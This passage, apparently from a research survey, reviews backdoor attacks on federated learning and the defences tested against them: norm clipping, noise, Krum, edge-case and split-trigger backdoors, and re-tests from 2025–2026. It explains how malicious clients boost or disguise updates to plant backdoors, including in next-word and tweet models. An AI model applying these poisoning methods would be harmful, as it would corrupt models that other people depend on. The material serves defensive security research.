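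In the test of clipping, one attacker took part in every round. In most rounds, 90 per cent of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 10 therefore allowed the attacker an update at least five times as long as a typical honest one, and the backdoor survived. It also survived a limit of 5. A limit of 3 stopped it with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) reports that backdoor accuracy fell from 89 to 5 per cent at that limit.

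The defence works here because honest updates are short and the backdoor needs a long one, so a limit on update length can be set between the two. The method does not guarantee such a gap on other tasks.

### Adding a little noise

Sun and colleagues also tried weak differential privacy, in which the server clips the updates and then adds a small random number to every parameter:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert \Delta_k \rVert_2 / M\right)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

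The last term is random noise, drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. The Google researchers combined it with the limit of 5, which had failed on its own. Adding the noise lowered backdoor accuracy further and barely reduced ordinary accuracy. They don't explain why noise affects the backdoor more than the main task. A plausible reason is that 29 honest clients repair the damage to digit recognition in every round, while only one client repairs the backdoor.

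The paper is unclear about how much noise was added. Its text gives 0.025 as the variance, but the figure's label reads σ = 0.025, which would make it the standard deviation. If 0.025 is the variance, the standard deviation is about 0.158, more than six times as large. The label seems more likely to be right, because σ normally denotes the standard deviation and the stated aim was to add only a little noise. Naseri and colleagues repeat the confusion by describing noise with "variance σ = 0.025".

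Even when read correctly, the 2019 noise level does not carry over to other models. *SoK* (2026), a re-test of backdoor attacks on federated learning, found that noise of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005 lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.1, 4.7 and 16.1 percentage points in a single run. It settled on 0.0005, a fiftieth of the 2019 figure, which lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Noise can also break a model. In one replay, clipping and noise together drove some of the model's stored variances below zero after 14 rounds, though a real variance cannot be negative. These variances are part of batch normalisation, which keeps a network's internal signals on a steady scale and which the small digit model did not use.

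Sun and colleagues picked both the limit and the noise by hand and called automatic methods for choosing them an open research direction. Google's TensorFlow Federated library now has one, *tff.learning.dp_aggregator*, which adjusts the clipping limit during training, adds noise, and zeroes out extremely large values in case a client's data are corrupt. The limit can follow a chosen quantile of the clients' update lengths, such as the length that 90 per cent of them stay under. This spares the operator from guessing how long honest updates will be, but a backdoor may still fit under the limit. A low quantile can also harm the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues decided against using the median length as the limit for their word predictor because it greatly reduced accuracy.

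### The same defences on four tasks

In a 2022 paper at the security conference NDSS, Naseri and colleagues re-ran the digit experiment and extended it to three other tasks. On digits they used 2,400 clients and selected 24 per round, one of them malicious. They used a different backdoor, in which the attacker turned one corner pixel from black to white and labelled those images as 0. In the other tasks, the attacker tried to make the model label red cars as cats in CIFAR-10 photographs and classify any Sentiment140 tweet containing "I feel great" as negative. On Reddit comments, the aim was to make it complete sentences about London with chosen words, as in "living in London is cheap".

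Each run lasted 300 rounds with one attacker in every round, and the results are averages over five runs:

| Task | Clients per round | Limit | Backdoor accuracy, no defence | With clipping | With clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 24 | 3 | 88% | 7% | not given |
| Digits | 24 | 5 | 88% | 37% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 26% | 14% |
| Reddit, three sentences | about 10 | 10 | 78–83% | 60–70% | 55–60% |
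| Sentiment140 | about 99 | 15 | 95% | 43% | 35% |

The digit results support the 2019 finding and also show that clipping on digits doesn't depend on honest clients having the targeted inputs. No honest client has images with the attacker's pixel, so none trains directly against this backdoor, but a clipping limit of 3 still nearly eliminated it.

The results in the other rows are less encouraging. Clipping did not reduce ordinary accuracy on any task, but on Reddit the backdoor still worked more than half the time. Adding noise on Reddit weakened the backdoor only slightly further and lowered the word predictor's accuracy from 20 to 17 per cent. Some of the difference between tasks comes from the attacker's larger share of the round on Reddit and CIFAR-10, where one client in ten was malicious. This doesn't explain all of it, because the tweet classifier kept a backdoor accuracy of 43 per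 cent when only one client in 99 was malicious.

Clipping fails when there are many attackers, as the expression $\alpha M$ suggests. In a second set of digit experiments, all 100 clients took part in every round. With 50 of them malicious and a clipping limit of 5, backdoor accuracy was 47 per cent, compared with 98 per cent undefended, and ordinary accuracy fell from 96 to 91 per cent. On CIFAR-10 with half the clients malicious, backdoor accuracy fell only from 85 to 68 per cent.

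Weak differential privacy gives almost no privacy. Full differential privacy guarantees that including one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. At $\varepsilon = 3$ the factor is about 20. Each round of training increases the total $\varepsilon$. Under the weak version, the server adds a little noise in every round without tracking this total, which ends up too large to guarantee much. Naseri and colleagues compared the weak version with the full one, which tracks the total. On digits at $\varepsilon = 3$, the full version cut backdoor accuracy to 6 per cent, but ordinary accuracy fell to 78 per cent.

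They conclude that full differential privacy defends better than the 2019 methods, which holds against a limit of 5, with or without noise. Their own run with a limit of 3 left backdoor accuracy at 7 per cent and ordinary accuracy at around 90. Compared with that run, full differential privacy lowered backdoor accuracy by one point and ordinary accuracy by about twelve. For someone who only wants to stop the backdoor on this task, the plain limit of 3 is the better choice.

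In another version of differential privacy, each client adds noise during its own training, so a malicious client can leave it out. When Naseri and colleagues let the attackers do this, the backdoor worked better than with no defence at all. Having the server add the noise avoids this problem. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that differential privacy makes federated learning more robust. In its experiments, defences that filter updates could detect attackers who ignored the privacy rules, but complying with the rules hid the statistical features that those defences rely on.

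### Why the 2018 and 2019 papers disagree about clipping

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tested clipping with noise a year earlier and concluded that it weakens the attack only at the cost of ordinary accuracy. Sun and colleagues found that it stops the attack at almost no cost. The two tests differed in nearly every respect:

| | Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Next word in Reddit posts | Handwritten digits |
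| Model | Recurrent network, 10 million parameters | Five-layer image classifier |
| Targeted inputs | Trigger sentences that few people write | 7s by chosen writers, which honest clients hold with correct labels |
| Clients per round | 1,000 | 30 |
| Malicious share | Effective from 5% | 3.3% |
| Limit on length | 15 in the noise tests | 3, 5 and 10 |
| Malicious share × limit | 0.75 | 0.10, 0.17 and 0.33 |
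| When they measured success | After one malicious round | Throughout training |

The malicious shares, 5 and 3.3 per cent, are close and explain little by themselves, but the limits on the size of each update explain more. Fifty attackers in 1,000 with a limit of 15 can move a model by 0.75 in one round, enough for the "pasta from Astoria" backdoor, while one attacker in 30 with a limit of 3 can move it by 0.10.

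Bagdasaryan and colleagues could not simply have used a limit of 3 as well, because update lengths in two different models are not comparable. The effect of a limit depends on how it compares with the updates honest clients need to send. On digits, a limit of 3 is above most honest updates. On Reddit, any limit low enough to stop the backdoor apparently also greatly reduced honest learning. Naseri and colleagues found something similar on Reddit, where a limit loose enough to preserve ordinary accuracy also left most of the backdoor. The task therefore seems to be the main reason for the disagreement.

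The choice of targeted inputs probably matters too. Honest clients hardly ever train on a sentence about pasta in Astoria, but thousands of people write 7s, and training on those may help counteract a backdoor that targets them. The pixel experiment shows that clipping can succeed on digits without this help, but the help may still matter on harder tasks.

The choice of success measure matters most when attackers appear rarely. Sun and colleagues plotted backdoor accuracy over the whole run along with its running average, which stays low if the backdoor appears once in ten rounds and fades in between. Such a run could fail by the running average but succeed by the single-round standard of Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

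Both sets of measurements show that clipping stops a lone attacker from replacing the model in one step, and neither rules out success by a large enough group. Whether a group could be that large is still disputed. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call 5 per cent realistic, which would mean 500,000 compromised phones in a population of 10 million.

### Stronger attacks under the same limit

Sun and colleagues tested one kind of backdoor on one small model. In their norm-bounded attack, the attacker looks for a model that already contains the backdoor within a distance of $M/\beta$ of the global model, then boosts the difference. They suggest that an attacker might do better by directly designing the most harmful update of length $M$, without boosting. Their attacker planned each round separately, but one who expects several turns might also plan across rounds. With a limit of 3 and one attacker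 per round, the global model can move 0.1 towards a distant backdoored model each time, and no single step has to contain a working backdoor.

The 2019 Google test leaves open how model size affects the attack. Researchers suspect that backdoors occupy a network's spare capacity. If so, a model much larger than the one tested might hold a backdoor with less loss of ordinary accuracy.

Clipping also requires someone to enforce the limit. Under secure aggregation the server can't measure individual updates, and a malicious client has no reason to clip its own. Sun and colleagues point to cryptographic proofs that an update is within the limit, but at the time these had no efficient implementation for this purpose.

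Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) were the first to challenge the 2019 conclusion, by choosing a different target. In *Attack of the Tails*, they used data from the same 3,383 writers, among other data, and reported that backdoors can survive norm clipping when they target inputs that honest clients hardly ever hold.

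## Edge-case backdoors, the 2020 reply

*Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*, by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, appeared at the main NeurIPS conference in 2020. Its subtitle is a reply to the title of the 2019 Google paper.

### Why rare inputs are easier targets

An edge-case backdoor makes a model err on inputs that are natural but rare, such as photographs of aircraft in one airline's colours. A set of labelled examples $D_{\text{edge}}$ counts as edge-case if

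$$P_X(x) \le p \quad\text{for every } (x, y) \in D_{\text{edge}}$$

$P_X(x)$ is the probability of the input $x$, $p$ is a small number above zero, and $y$ is the label the attacker wants. Wang and colleagues exclude inputs with probability zero because a defender can recognise inputs that never occur more easily than rare ones.

Wang and colleagues could not know the true probability of an image, so they estimated it. They ran ordinary examples through a trained model, recorded the output of one of its last layers, and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to these numbers for each class. They counted an input as rare if it fell far from every distribution. Digits from Swedish church records of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries fell much further out than the digits in MNIST, a standard test collection. One of the conference's reviewers objected that almost any images from outside MNIST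 would do the same, which left the idea loosely defined. In the experiments, Wang and colleagues chose the rare examples by hand, and "edge-case" meant only that the training data contained nothing like them.

The same reviewer asked how this differed from the 2018 backdoor on cars with racing stripes. The two hardly differ in their choice of target. Honest clients in the 2018 image experiment held none of the attacker's cars, so those backdoors were already edge-case in practice. The 2020 paper adds a theory of why such targets are hard to defend, and it tests the attack against defences that Bagdasaryan and colleagues had not faced.

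In the 2019 experiments, honest clients trained against the backdoor with correctly labelled 7s, and norm clipping could shrink the large update it needed. Rare inputs weaken both protections. In the earlier one-parameter example, honest clients kept the parameter near 1.07 when the attacker's updates were clipped, short of the attacker's goal of 1.20. If no honest client has the targeted input, no honest update specifically corrects the parameter, and even an attacker who appears only every tenth round passes 1.20 in round 61. Clipping then only slows the attack, apart from any erosion of the backdoor that honest training causes incidentally.

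Backdooring rare inputs also takes a smaller change to the model. The 2019 attacker wanted the model to read one person's 7 as a 1 but still read the next person's 7 correctly, even though the two images can look almost alike. A model can treat an unfamiliar kind of image differently without changing its answers on familiar ones.

### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Wang and colleagues formalise this intuition in their Theorem 1, which shows that a model vulnerable to adversarial examples also has a backdoored version nearby, under a condition on one of its layers. Adversarial examples are slightly altered inputs that fool a finished model.

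The theorem concerns a fully connected network, in which each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and sets negative results to zero. Write $a_j$ for the list that reaches layer $l$ when the network processes example $j$, and $W_l$ for that layer's weights. Suppose that for every edge-case input $i$ there is an alteration of length less than $\varepsilon$ that makes the original network give the attacker's label, and write $\tilde a_i$ for the list that reaches layer $l$ from the altered input. The attacker leaves every other layer alone and looks for new weights $W'_l$ with

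$$W'_l\,a_j = W_l\,a_j \ \text{ for ordinary examples}, \qquad W'_l\,a_i = W_l\,\tilde a_i \ \text{ for edge cases.}$$

The changed weights leave the layer's output on ordinary examples the same as before, so the network's answers don't change. On an edge case, they make the layer's output what the altered input would have produced, so the later layers give the attacker's label even though the input is unaltered.

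These are linear equations, and if they have a solution the smallest one satisfies

$$\max_{i,\,j}\ \frac{\lVert W_l(\tilde a_i - a_i)\rVert}{\lVert a_i - a_j\rVert}\ \le\ \lVert W_l - W'_l\rVert\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho_l}$$

The size of a matrix here is the most by which it can stretch a vector, and every layer starts with a size of at most 1. $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of edge cases. $\rho_l$ measures how distinct the lists $a$ are from one another, and it shrinks towards zero when some of them are nearly combinations of the rest. (The theorem as printed has the whole of $\tilde a_i$ in the left-hand fraction, but the proof supports only the difference, as written here.)

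The left-hand side gives the argument for choosing rare targets. If the backdoor has to shift the layer's output by 0.1 for an input whose list lies 0.01 from that of an ordinary example, the weights must change by at least 10. At a distance of 1, the minimum change is 0.1. The right-hand side guarantees that a small change is enough when adversarial alterations are small and the examples are distinct. The same argument bounds the L2 length of the change, which norm clipping limits.

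The equations are certain to have a solution only if no list is a combination of the others, which requires the layer to receive at least as many numbers as there are examples. In the CIFAR-10 classifier that Wang and colleagues attacked, the only fully connected layer receives 512 numbers, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The condition could hold for a few hundred examples, but then unchanged behaviour is guaranteed only on those examples. A second reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper doubted the condition because the lists inside real networks are highly correlated. That correlation makes $\rho_l$ tiny. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, 100 edge cases and $\rho_l = 0.1$, the upper bound is 50, which is useless when the whole layer has a size of at most 1. Backdoors may well exist where the condition fails, but the theorem then gives no reason to expect them.

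A second gap is that a backdoored model can exist without an attacker being able to reach it. Solving the equations requires the lists for all the ordinary examples, which are on other people's devices. A real attacker trains on local data, hoping to reach a similar model, and then has to get the change through the server's averaging. Wang and colleagues infer that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, a problem that was far from solved in 2020. That inference holds if a defence has to ensure that no backdoored model exists nearby, but a server only has to stop attackers from reaching one. In 2019 a clipping limit of 3 stopped them for the digit classifier without making it any more resistant to adversarial examples.

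### Two results on detection

A server might instead examine the finished model. Wang and colleagues offer two propositions against this.

Suppose the defender has the trained network $f$ and a function $g$ that gives the right answers. Proposition 1 is that deciding whether the two ever disagree is NP-hard. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition looks like "A or B or not C". For any such list, one can quickly build a network that outputs zero everywhere unless a satisfying choice exists, so checking whether the network ever differs from the zero function solves the 3-SAT problem. No known method solves every 3-SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

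Proposition 2 concerns searches that use a network's gradients to look for suspicious behaviour. It uses two functions of $n$ numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Both functions are zero except in a small region where they differ, so a search that starts outside that region has no gradient to follow.

The published construction of this region contains a mistake. The functions differ where the average of the $n$ numbers exceeds one half, and Wang and colleagues put the probability of that at no more than $e^{-n/2}$. The numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the probability is actually one half. The proposition still holds if the threshold is raised to three quarters, because the probability is then at most $e^{-n/8}$, or about four in a million when $n$ is 100.

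Both propositions are about worst cases. The first rules out a fast method that never fails on any network, including networks built to encode logic puzzles, but one that usually works on image classifiers could still exist. It also assumes the defender must find any disagreement, though a useful detector could look only for harmful ones. The second depends on a hand-made pair of functions and evenly spread inputs. The reviewers of Wang and colleagues' paper questioned the even spread, and whether the photographs and tweets in the experiments were nearly as rare as the proposition requires. Neither proposition applies to defences such as clipping, which limit updates without looking for a backdoor.

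### Five tasks and the share of attackers

The paper's argument depends more on its experiments. Wang and colleagues started from models that already worked, continued federated training for 300 to 600 rounds, and let one attacker take part at regular intervals. As in the 2019 tests, this schedule corresponds to a share of malicious clients in the population under random selection, shown in the last two columns below.

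| Task | Rare inputs and the attacker's label | Clients | Per round | Attacker appears | Malicious share | Malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Southwest Airlines planes as trucks | 200 | 10 | Every 10 rounds | 1% | 2 |
| EMNIST digits | 7s from Swedish church records as 1s | 3,383 | 30 | Every 10 rounds | 0.33% | 11 |
| ImageNet photographs | People in Cretan costume as an unrelated class | 1,000 | 10 | Every 4 rounds | 2.5% | 25 |
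| Sentiment140 tweets | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative | 1,948 | 10 | Every 10 rounds | 1% | 19 |
| Reddit, next word | Sentences about Athens with an unflattering ending | 80,000 | 100 | Every 10 rounds | 0.1% | 80 |
| *2019 clipping test* | *7s by chosen writers as 1s* | *3,383* | *30* | *Every round* | *3.3%* | *113* |

The Reddit row is uncertain because the main text gives 100 clients per round and the appendix gives 10. The appendix's figure would raise the share to 1 per cent and the number of malicious clients to 800.

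The attackers needed few examples. For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photographs of Southwest planes, kept 49 for testing, and turned the other 196 into 784 training images by rotating them. For the digit task, the attacker used 66 Swedish 7s mixed with 100 ordinary digits.

The digit task allows the closest comparison with 2019 because it has the same number of clients and the same round size, although the 2020 team divided the images among clients artificially rather than by writer. With 0.33 per cent of clients malicious, the 2020 backdoor worked, whereas the 2019 backdoor had largely failed even without a defence. Wang and colleagues say an attacker needs 0.5 to 1 per cent of users, and the 2019 attack faded as the share fell below 1 per cent. Choosing rare inputs therefore lowers the requirement, but on these figures only by a factor of two or three. In at least three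 of the five tasks, at least 1 per cent of clients are malicious.

"Attack of the Tails" varied how often attackers took part in training on CIFAR-10. In some runs clients were selected at random, and attackers made up between 0.5 and 5 per cent of them. In others an attacker took part on a fixed schedule, from every round to every hundredth round. Rarer attackers planted the backdoor more slowly, but the paper reports that even a very infrequent attacker succeeds if training goes on long enough. With 200 clients, though, 0.5 per cent is one client who takes part every twenty rounds on average, or about 25 times in 500. A phone that takes part once or twice cannot do this alone, so the attacker would need a steady supply of other phones.

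### Results against the defences

Some attackers only poisoned their data, mixing rare and ordinary examples. Others controlled the whole client and kept its model within a set distance of the global model during training, much like the norm-bounded attack of 2019. Some of these also boosted the update, after keeping it small enough that the boosted version stayed within the limit.

Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker on CIFAR-10, digits and tweets. They tried norm clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median as defences. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates closest to the others, instead of keeping only one as Krum does. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The clipping limit was 2 on CIFAR-10 and digits and 1.5 on tweets. The table gives the results for the two tasks they discuss in most detail.

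| Defence | Data poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Data poisoning, tweets | Full control of the client, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Attack works | Attack works | Attack works |
| Geometric median | Attack works | Attack works | Attack works |
| Multi-Krum | Blocked | Attack works | Attack works |
| Krum | Blocked | Blocked | Attack works |

The most important result is that data poisoning succeeded against clipping, because data poisoning had failed in 2018 and is the only attack left under Google's new design. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier failure partly to too few rare examples in the attacker's data. In their own tests, mixtures with few rare images also produced weak backdoors.

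The clipping results extend those of 2019 rather than contradict them. On digits, the clipping limit was 2, tighter than the limit of 3 that had stopped the 2019 attack. With 30 equally weighted clients, one attacker can then move the global model by at most 0.067 per appearance, less than the 0.1 that was too small for the 2019 attack to work. But the attacker appears 50 times over 500 rounds, and steps in the same direction can add up to 3.3. Clipping protects a model when honest training undoes each of these steps before the next one arrives.

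Krum blocked the data-poisoning attack because training on mislabelled pictures produced an update far from the others. Attackers with full control kept their updates close enough to the others for Krum to choose one, and their model then became the global model, as in the 2018 experiments. One reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper asked why the comparison left out the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which averages each parameter after dropping its highest and lowest values.

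The evidence on weak differential privacy is mixed. The paper's introduction lists it among the defences that the attacks withstand. In a later experiment on CIFAR-10, enough noise did stop the backdoor, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy. A reviewer was surprised that the noise had so little effect elsewhere and suspected that it was poorly calibrated, since ordinary accuracy had barely changed either.

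Wang and colleagues write that they "do not claim that our attacks are robust to *any* defense mechanism", and they leave open whether an effective defence exists. They expect edge-case failures to be rare and limited to few users, but to disproportionately affect small groups, such as people whose clothes or handwriting are uncommon in the data.

### When honest clients hold the rare inputs

If the attack works because its inputs are rare, it should weaken when honest clients hold them too. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving some of the rare examples, with correct labels, to a few honest clients. When the attacker kept half the examples and about 2 per cent of honest clients held the other half, the attack weakened but was still fairly strong. When the attacker kept a tenth and about 5 per cent of honest clients held the rest, the attack weakened further. The pattern was the same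 on all five tasks.

A reviewer had expected an even split to hurt the attack much more, since there would be as many correct labels as incorrect ones. A rough count for CIFAR-10 suggests why it did not. The honest clients and the attacker each hold 392 of the 784 training images. The four honest clients together take part about twice in ten rounds, contributing some 196 correctly labelled images, while the attacker takes part once with all 392 of its own. In the other split, ten honest clients take part about five times in ten rounds and contribute roughly 350 images, while the attacker contributes 78. The balance of labels in each stretch of training matters, and it depends on which clients take part as well as how many images each holds.

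Model size also matters, a point the 2019 paper had left open. Wang and colleagues halved and doubled the width of the CIFAR-10 network and tried four sizes of the tweet classifier. Larger models took the backdoor more easily. Shrinking a model therefore offers some defence, but the smaller models were also worse at their ordinary task.

### Filters that also reject honest clients

A client whose owner photographs Southwest planes and labels them correctly sends an unusual update, as does an attacker who labels the same planes as trucks. Krum measures only how far an update lies from the others and has no access to the labels.

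Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest pictures between the attacker and ten honest clients out of 200, then counted how often the server used each one's updates. Krum never chose any of the eleven, so it blocked the attacker but also kept the model from learning about Southwest planes from the honest clients. Choosing clients without regard to their data would have picked one of the ten honest ones about one time in twenty. Multi-Krum used some of the honest clients' updates, mostly when several of these clients were in the same round and so their updates resembled one another.

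In a second experiment, 91 honest clients took part in every round with random shares of CIFAR-10. One of them also had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. An attacker spent 50 rounds trying to have Southwest planes classed as trucks. Fairness here was the ratio between the accuracy of the worst-served client and that of the best-served:

$$\text{accuracy parity ratio} = \frac{\min_i p_i}{\max_i p_i}$$

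where $p_i$ is the model's accuracy on client $i$'s data. If one client gets 20 per cent accuracy and another 80, the ratio is 0.25. Krum rejected both the attacker and the client with the WOW planes. The backdoor failed, the model could not recognise WOW planes, and the ratio was low. Without a defence the ratio was higher and the backdoor succeeded.

The experiment is an extreme case. An even share of CIFAR-10 among 91 clients is about 550 images, so more than half of that client's data was one unusual kind of plane. Krum is also the harshest filter in the comparison, because it discards all but one update in each round. Still, the weak differential privacy test showed a similar effect without any filter. As the noise grew, accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes fell further than accuracy on ordinary planes or on the whole test set. Noise does the most damage to what the model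 has learned from few examples, whether those examples come from a backdoor or from a minority's data.

A strict filter harms unusual clients but barely changes average accuracy, so the operator may never notice the harm. Clipping keeps part of every unusual update, but edge-case data poisoning succeeded against it.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) re-ran the edge-case attack under common conditions for *BackFed*, a benchmark of attacks and defences. They made 10 per cent of clients malicious, and the server chose clients at random. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds. One test used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, and another used handwritten digits and letters from 3,550 writers. In the table below, backdoor accuracy is averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and the last column gives the accuracy of a model trained under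 each rule with no attacker.

| How the server combines updates | Backdoor accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor accuracy, handwriting | Ordinary accuracy, handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 46.6% | 91.6% | 74.8% |
| Norm clipping | 46.8% | 93.8% | 73.3% |
| Krum | 32.5% | 96.5% | 68.2% |
| Median | 50.7% | 88.5% | 54.1% |
| Geometric median | 54.0% | 96.5% | 68.9% |
| Robust learning rate | 2.8% | 0.0% | 27.9% |

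Clipping made no difference to the edge-case backdoor on either task. The robust learning rate reverses the global model's step on a parameter when too few clients agree on its direction. It was the only rule in the table that stopped the attack on handwriting, but the resulting model was wrong nearly three times out of four. On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy under this rule was low on average but reached 100 per cent in at least one round.

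The backdoor also lasted on handwriting, where its success rate under plain averaging stayed above 50 per cent for 198 rounds after the attackers stopped, compared with 48 rounds for a backdoor triggered by a fixed patch of pixels. On CIFAR-10 its success rate was never above 50 per cent after the attack, and the fixed patch also worked better during the attack, succeeding 58.2 per cent of the time. Dao and colleagues conclude that the strength of edge-case attacks depends on the dataset. With a share ten times that of the 2020 CIFAR-10 experiment, the backdoor still worked less than half the time, so the 2020 result on that task does not carry over to every model and training setup.

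They also measured how well Multi-Krum identified attackers when given the number in each round. In the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10, 83.5 per cent of the updates it discarded were malicious. On handwriting, only 2.1 per cent were, which is worse than discarding updates at random, since roughly a tenth of all updates were malicious. Nearly every client it excluded there was honest, so it had the fairness problem of 2020 in a severe form without providing security in return.

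Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-tested the edge-case attack and several others with smaller malicious shares in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They used 100 clients with uneven data, computing power and connections, and varied the malicious share from 1 to 10 per cent. They chose ten clients at random in each round, and the server used plain averaging. On Texas100, a table of hospital records, the edge-case attack stayed effective at every share and did little damage to ordinary accuracy, while several other attacks did poorly. On other datasets, the effectiveness of many attacks varied widely from round to round. Chen and colleagues argue that fixed attacker schedules exaggerate the danger. This applies most to experiments that put attackers in every round, and less to the 2020 schedules, which correspond to shares of between 0.1 and 2.5 per cent.

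Other researchers have looked for triggers that are natural without being rare. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used an image editor to add sunglasses to faces, and trained malicious clients to make a hair-colour classifier label those people black-haired. For traffic signs, the trigger was a small blue cap above a stop sign, intended to make the model read it as a different sign. The malicious clients also kept their updates close to the global model. With plain averaging, the sunglasses trigger succeeded 81.3 per cent of the time and the cap every time. Under the Multi-Krum defence, the success rates were 84.5 and 98.4 per cent, compared with 52.1 and 63.4 per cent for an attack without the special training.

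Anyone can put on sunglasses, so this trigger is far easier to use than an old Swedish 7. But the attackers were much stronger than those of 2020. They controlled two of the eight clients, and all eight took part in every round. This is closer to a consortium of hospitals with two malicious members than to a population of phones. Herath and colleagues tested only edited pictures, not photographs of real sunglasses or caps, and did not test norm clipping. In the Multi-Krum run on faces, ordinary accuracy was 79.5 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent when only the six honest clients trained. An operator with a clean test set might notice that loss.

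## Split triggers and longer-lasting backdoors, re-tested

Two other influential attacks use ordinary triggers, rather than the unusual inputs of edge-case attacks, and change how the malicious clients train. One splits a trigger among several clients, and the other avoids changing the parameters that honest clients change most. Researchers have since re-tested both and traced some of the reported gains to the design of the original experiments.

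### One trigger, four attackers

In a pixel-pattern backdoor, every malicious client normally adds the same small mark to its training pictures. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) splits the mark into four short bars. Each of four malicious clients adds only one bar to its pictures and relabels them as the class the attacker wants, so no client trains on the whole mark. After the server averages the updates, the attacker gives the model pictures with all four bars.

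Xie and colleagues reported that this distributed backdoor attack was more effective, longer-lasting and harder to detect than an attack by a single attacker with the whole trigger. Many researchers built on the idea, and it became a standard test for new defences. *SoK*, a November 2026 re-test by Zhuotao Lian and colleagues, covers nineteen studies of distributed backdoors and fifteen other papers that run the 2020 attack for comparison.

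The original comparison had a flaw that the later studies repeated. It matched the number of trigger pixels but set four attackers with a split trigger against one with the whole trigger, and four attackers send more malicious updates. In the repeated version of the image attack, all four also took part in every round, filling four of the ten places. None of the nineteen studies compared a split trigger with a whole trigger used by the same attackers. Twelve did not measure what happened to the backdoor after the attackers left.

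### Separating the split from the extra attackers

Lian and colleagues ran three versions of the attack: one attacker with the whole trigger, four attackers with the whole trigger, and four attackers with one piece each. Comparing the first two gives the effect of adding attackers, and comparing the last two gives the effect of splitting the trigger. All three used the same clients, data and order of selection, so differences in luck could not explain the results. The main setting had 100 clients with uneven data, and the server chose ten at random each round. The attackers did not boost their updates. They could take part for 200 rounds, about 20 turns each, and 100 rounds of honest training followed.

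The study comprised 875 runs, with five repeats of each configuration. The table shows some of the results without a defence. Each cell gives the backdoor accuracy at the end of the attack, then the backdoor accuracy after the 100 honest rounds.

| Task and model | One attacker, whole trigger | Four attackers, whole trigger | Four attackers, one piece each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5%, 17.2% | 87.0%, 53.2% | 86.4%, 43.6% |
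| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3%, 23.7% | 81.1%, 60.8% | 75.4%, 44.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, dense network | 63.9%, 62.3% | 97.8%, 96.1% | 99.4%, 98.2% |
| MNIST digits, small convolutional network | 41.5%, 18.4% | 92.0%, 67.3% | 36.0%, 29.0% |

Adding attackers raised backdoor accuracy in every repeat of every configuration, with average gains ranging from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The largest gain came from a test with 14 attackers, while the largest with four attackers was 64.6 points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed backdoor accuracy by between −16.5 and +18.5 points where training for the split and unsplit versions could be tuned to the same extent.

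In the last row of the table, the split trigger scored 56 points lower than the whole one. Lian and colleagues had set the attackers' local training to two passes over their data, the smallest number that worked well for the whole trigger, but on this small network that was often too few to plant the split one. When both versions trained for six passes, the split trigger did slightly better on average.

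On CIFAR-10, splitting the trigger helped or hurt depending on where the pieces were. With the bars close together, as in the 2020 attack, the split trigger's accuracy after the honest rounds was 9.6 points below the whole trigger's. It was 3.8 points above with the bars eight pixels apart, and 16.6 points above with one bar in each corner of the picture. Moving the bars to the corners raised the split trigger's accuracy by 28.5 points but hardly changed the whole trigger's. The corner layout changes both the distance between the bars and their place at the edge of the picture, so it is unclear which matters.

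Lian and colleagues also reproduced a version of the 2020 attack in which each attacker sends one boosted update, in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger kept 8.5 points more accuracy than a lone attacker who sent one boosted update, which agrees with the original claim. But four attackers with the whole trigger kept 22.8 points more than the lone attacker, and a lone attacker who sent four boosted updates came within 6.1 points of the four attackers with the whole trigger. The advantage reported in 2020 therefore came from sending four malicious updates.

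Splitting the trigger did not hide the attack from filters either. FLTrust is a defence in which the server compares each update with one it computes from a small clean dataset. On CIFAR-10, it accepted 58.2 per cent of malicious updates with split triggers and 63.5 per cent of those with whole triggers. Clipping with noise left backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 60.7 per cent for split triggers and 71.5 per cent for whole ones, but reduced both to below half a per cent on MNIST digits. As in the earlier results, clipping protected digit classifiers much better than models for harder tasks.

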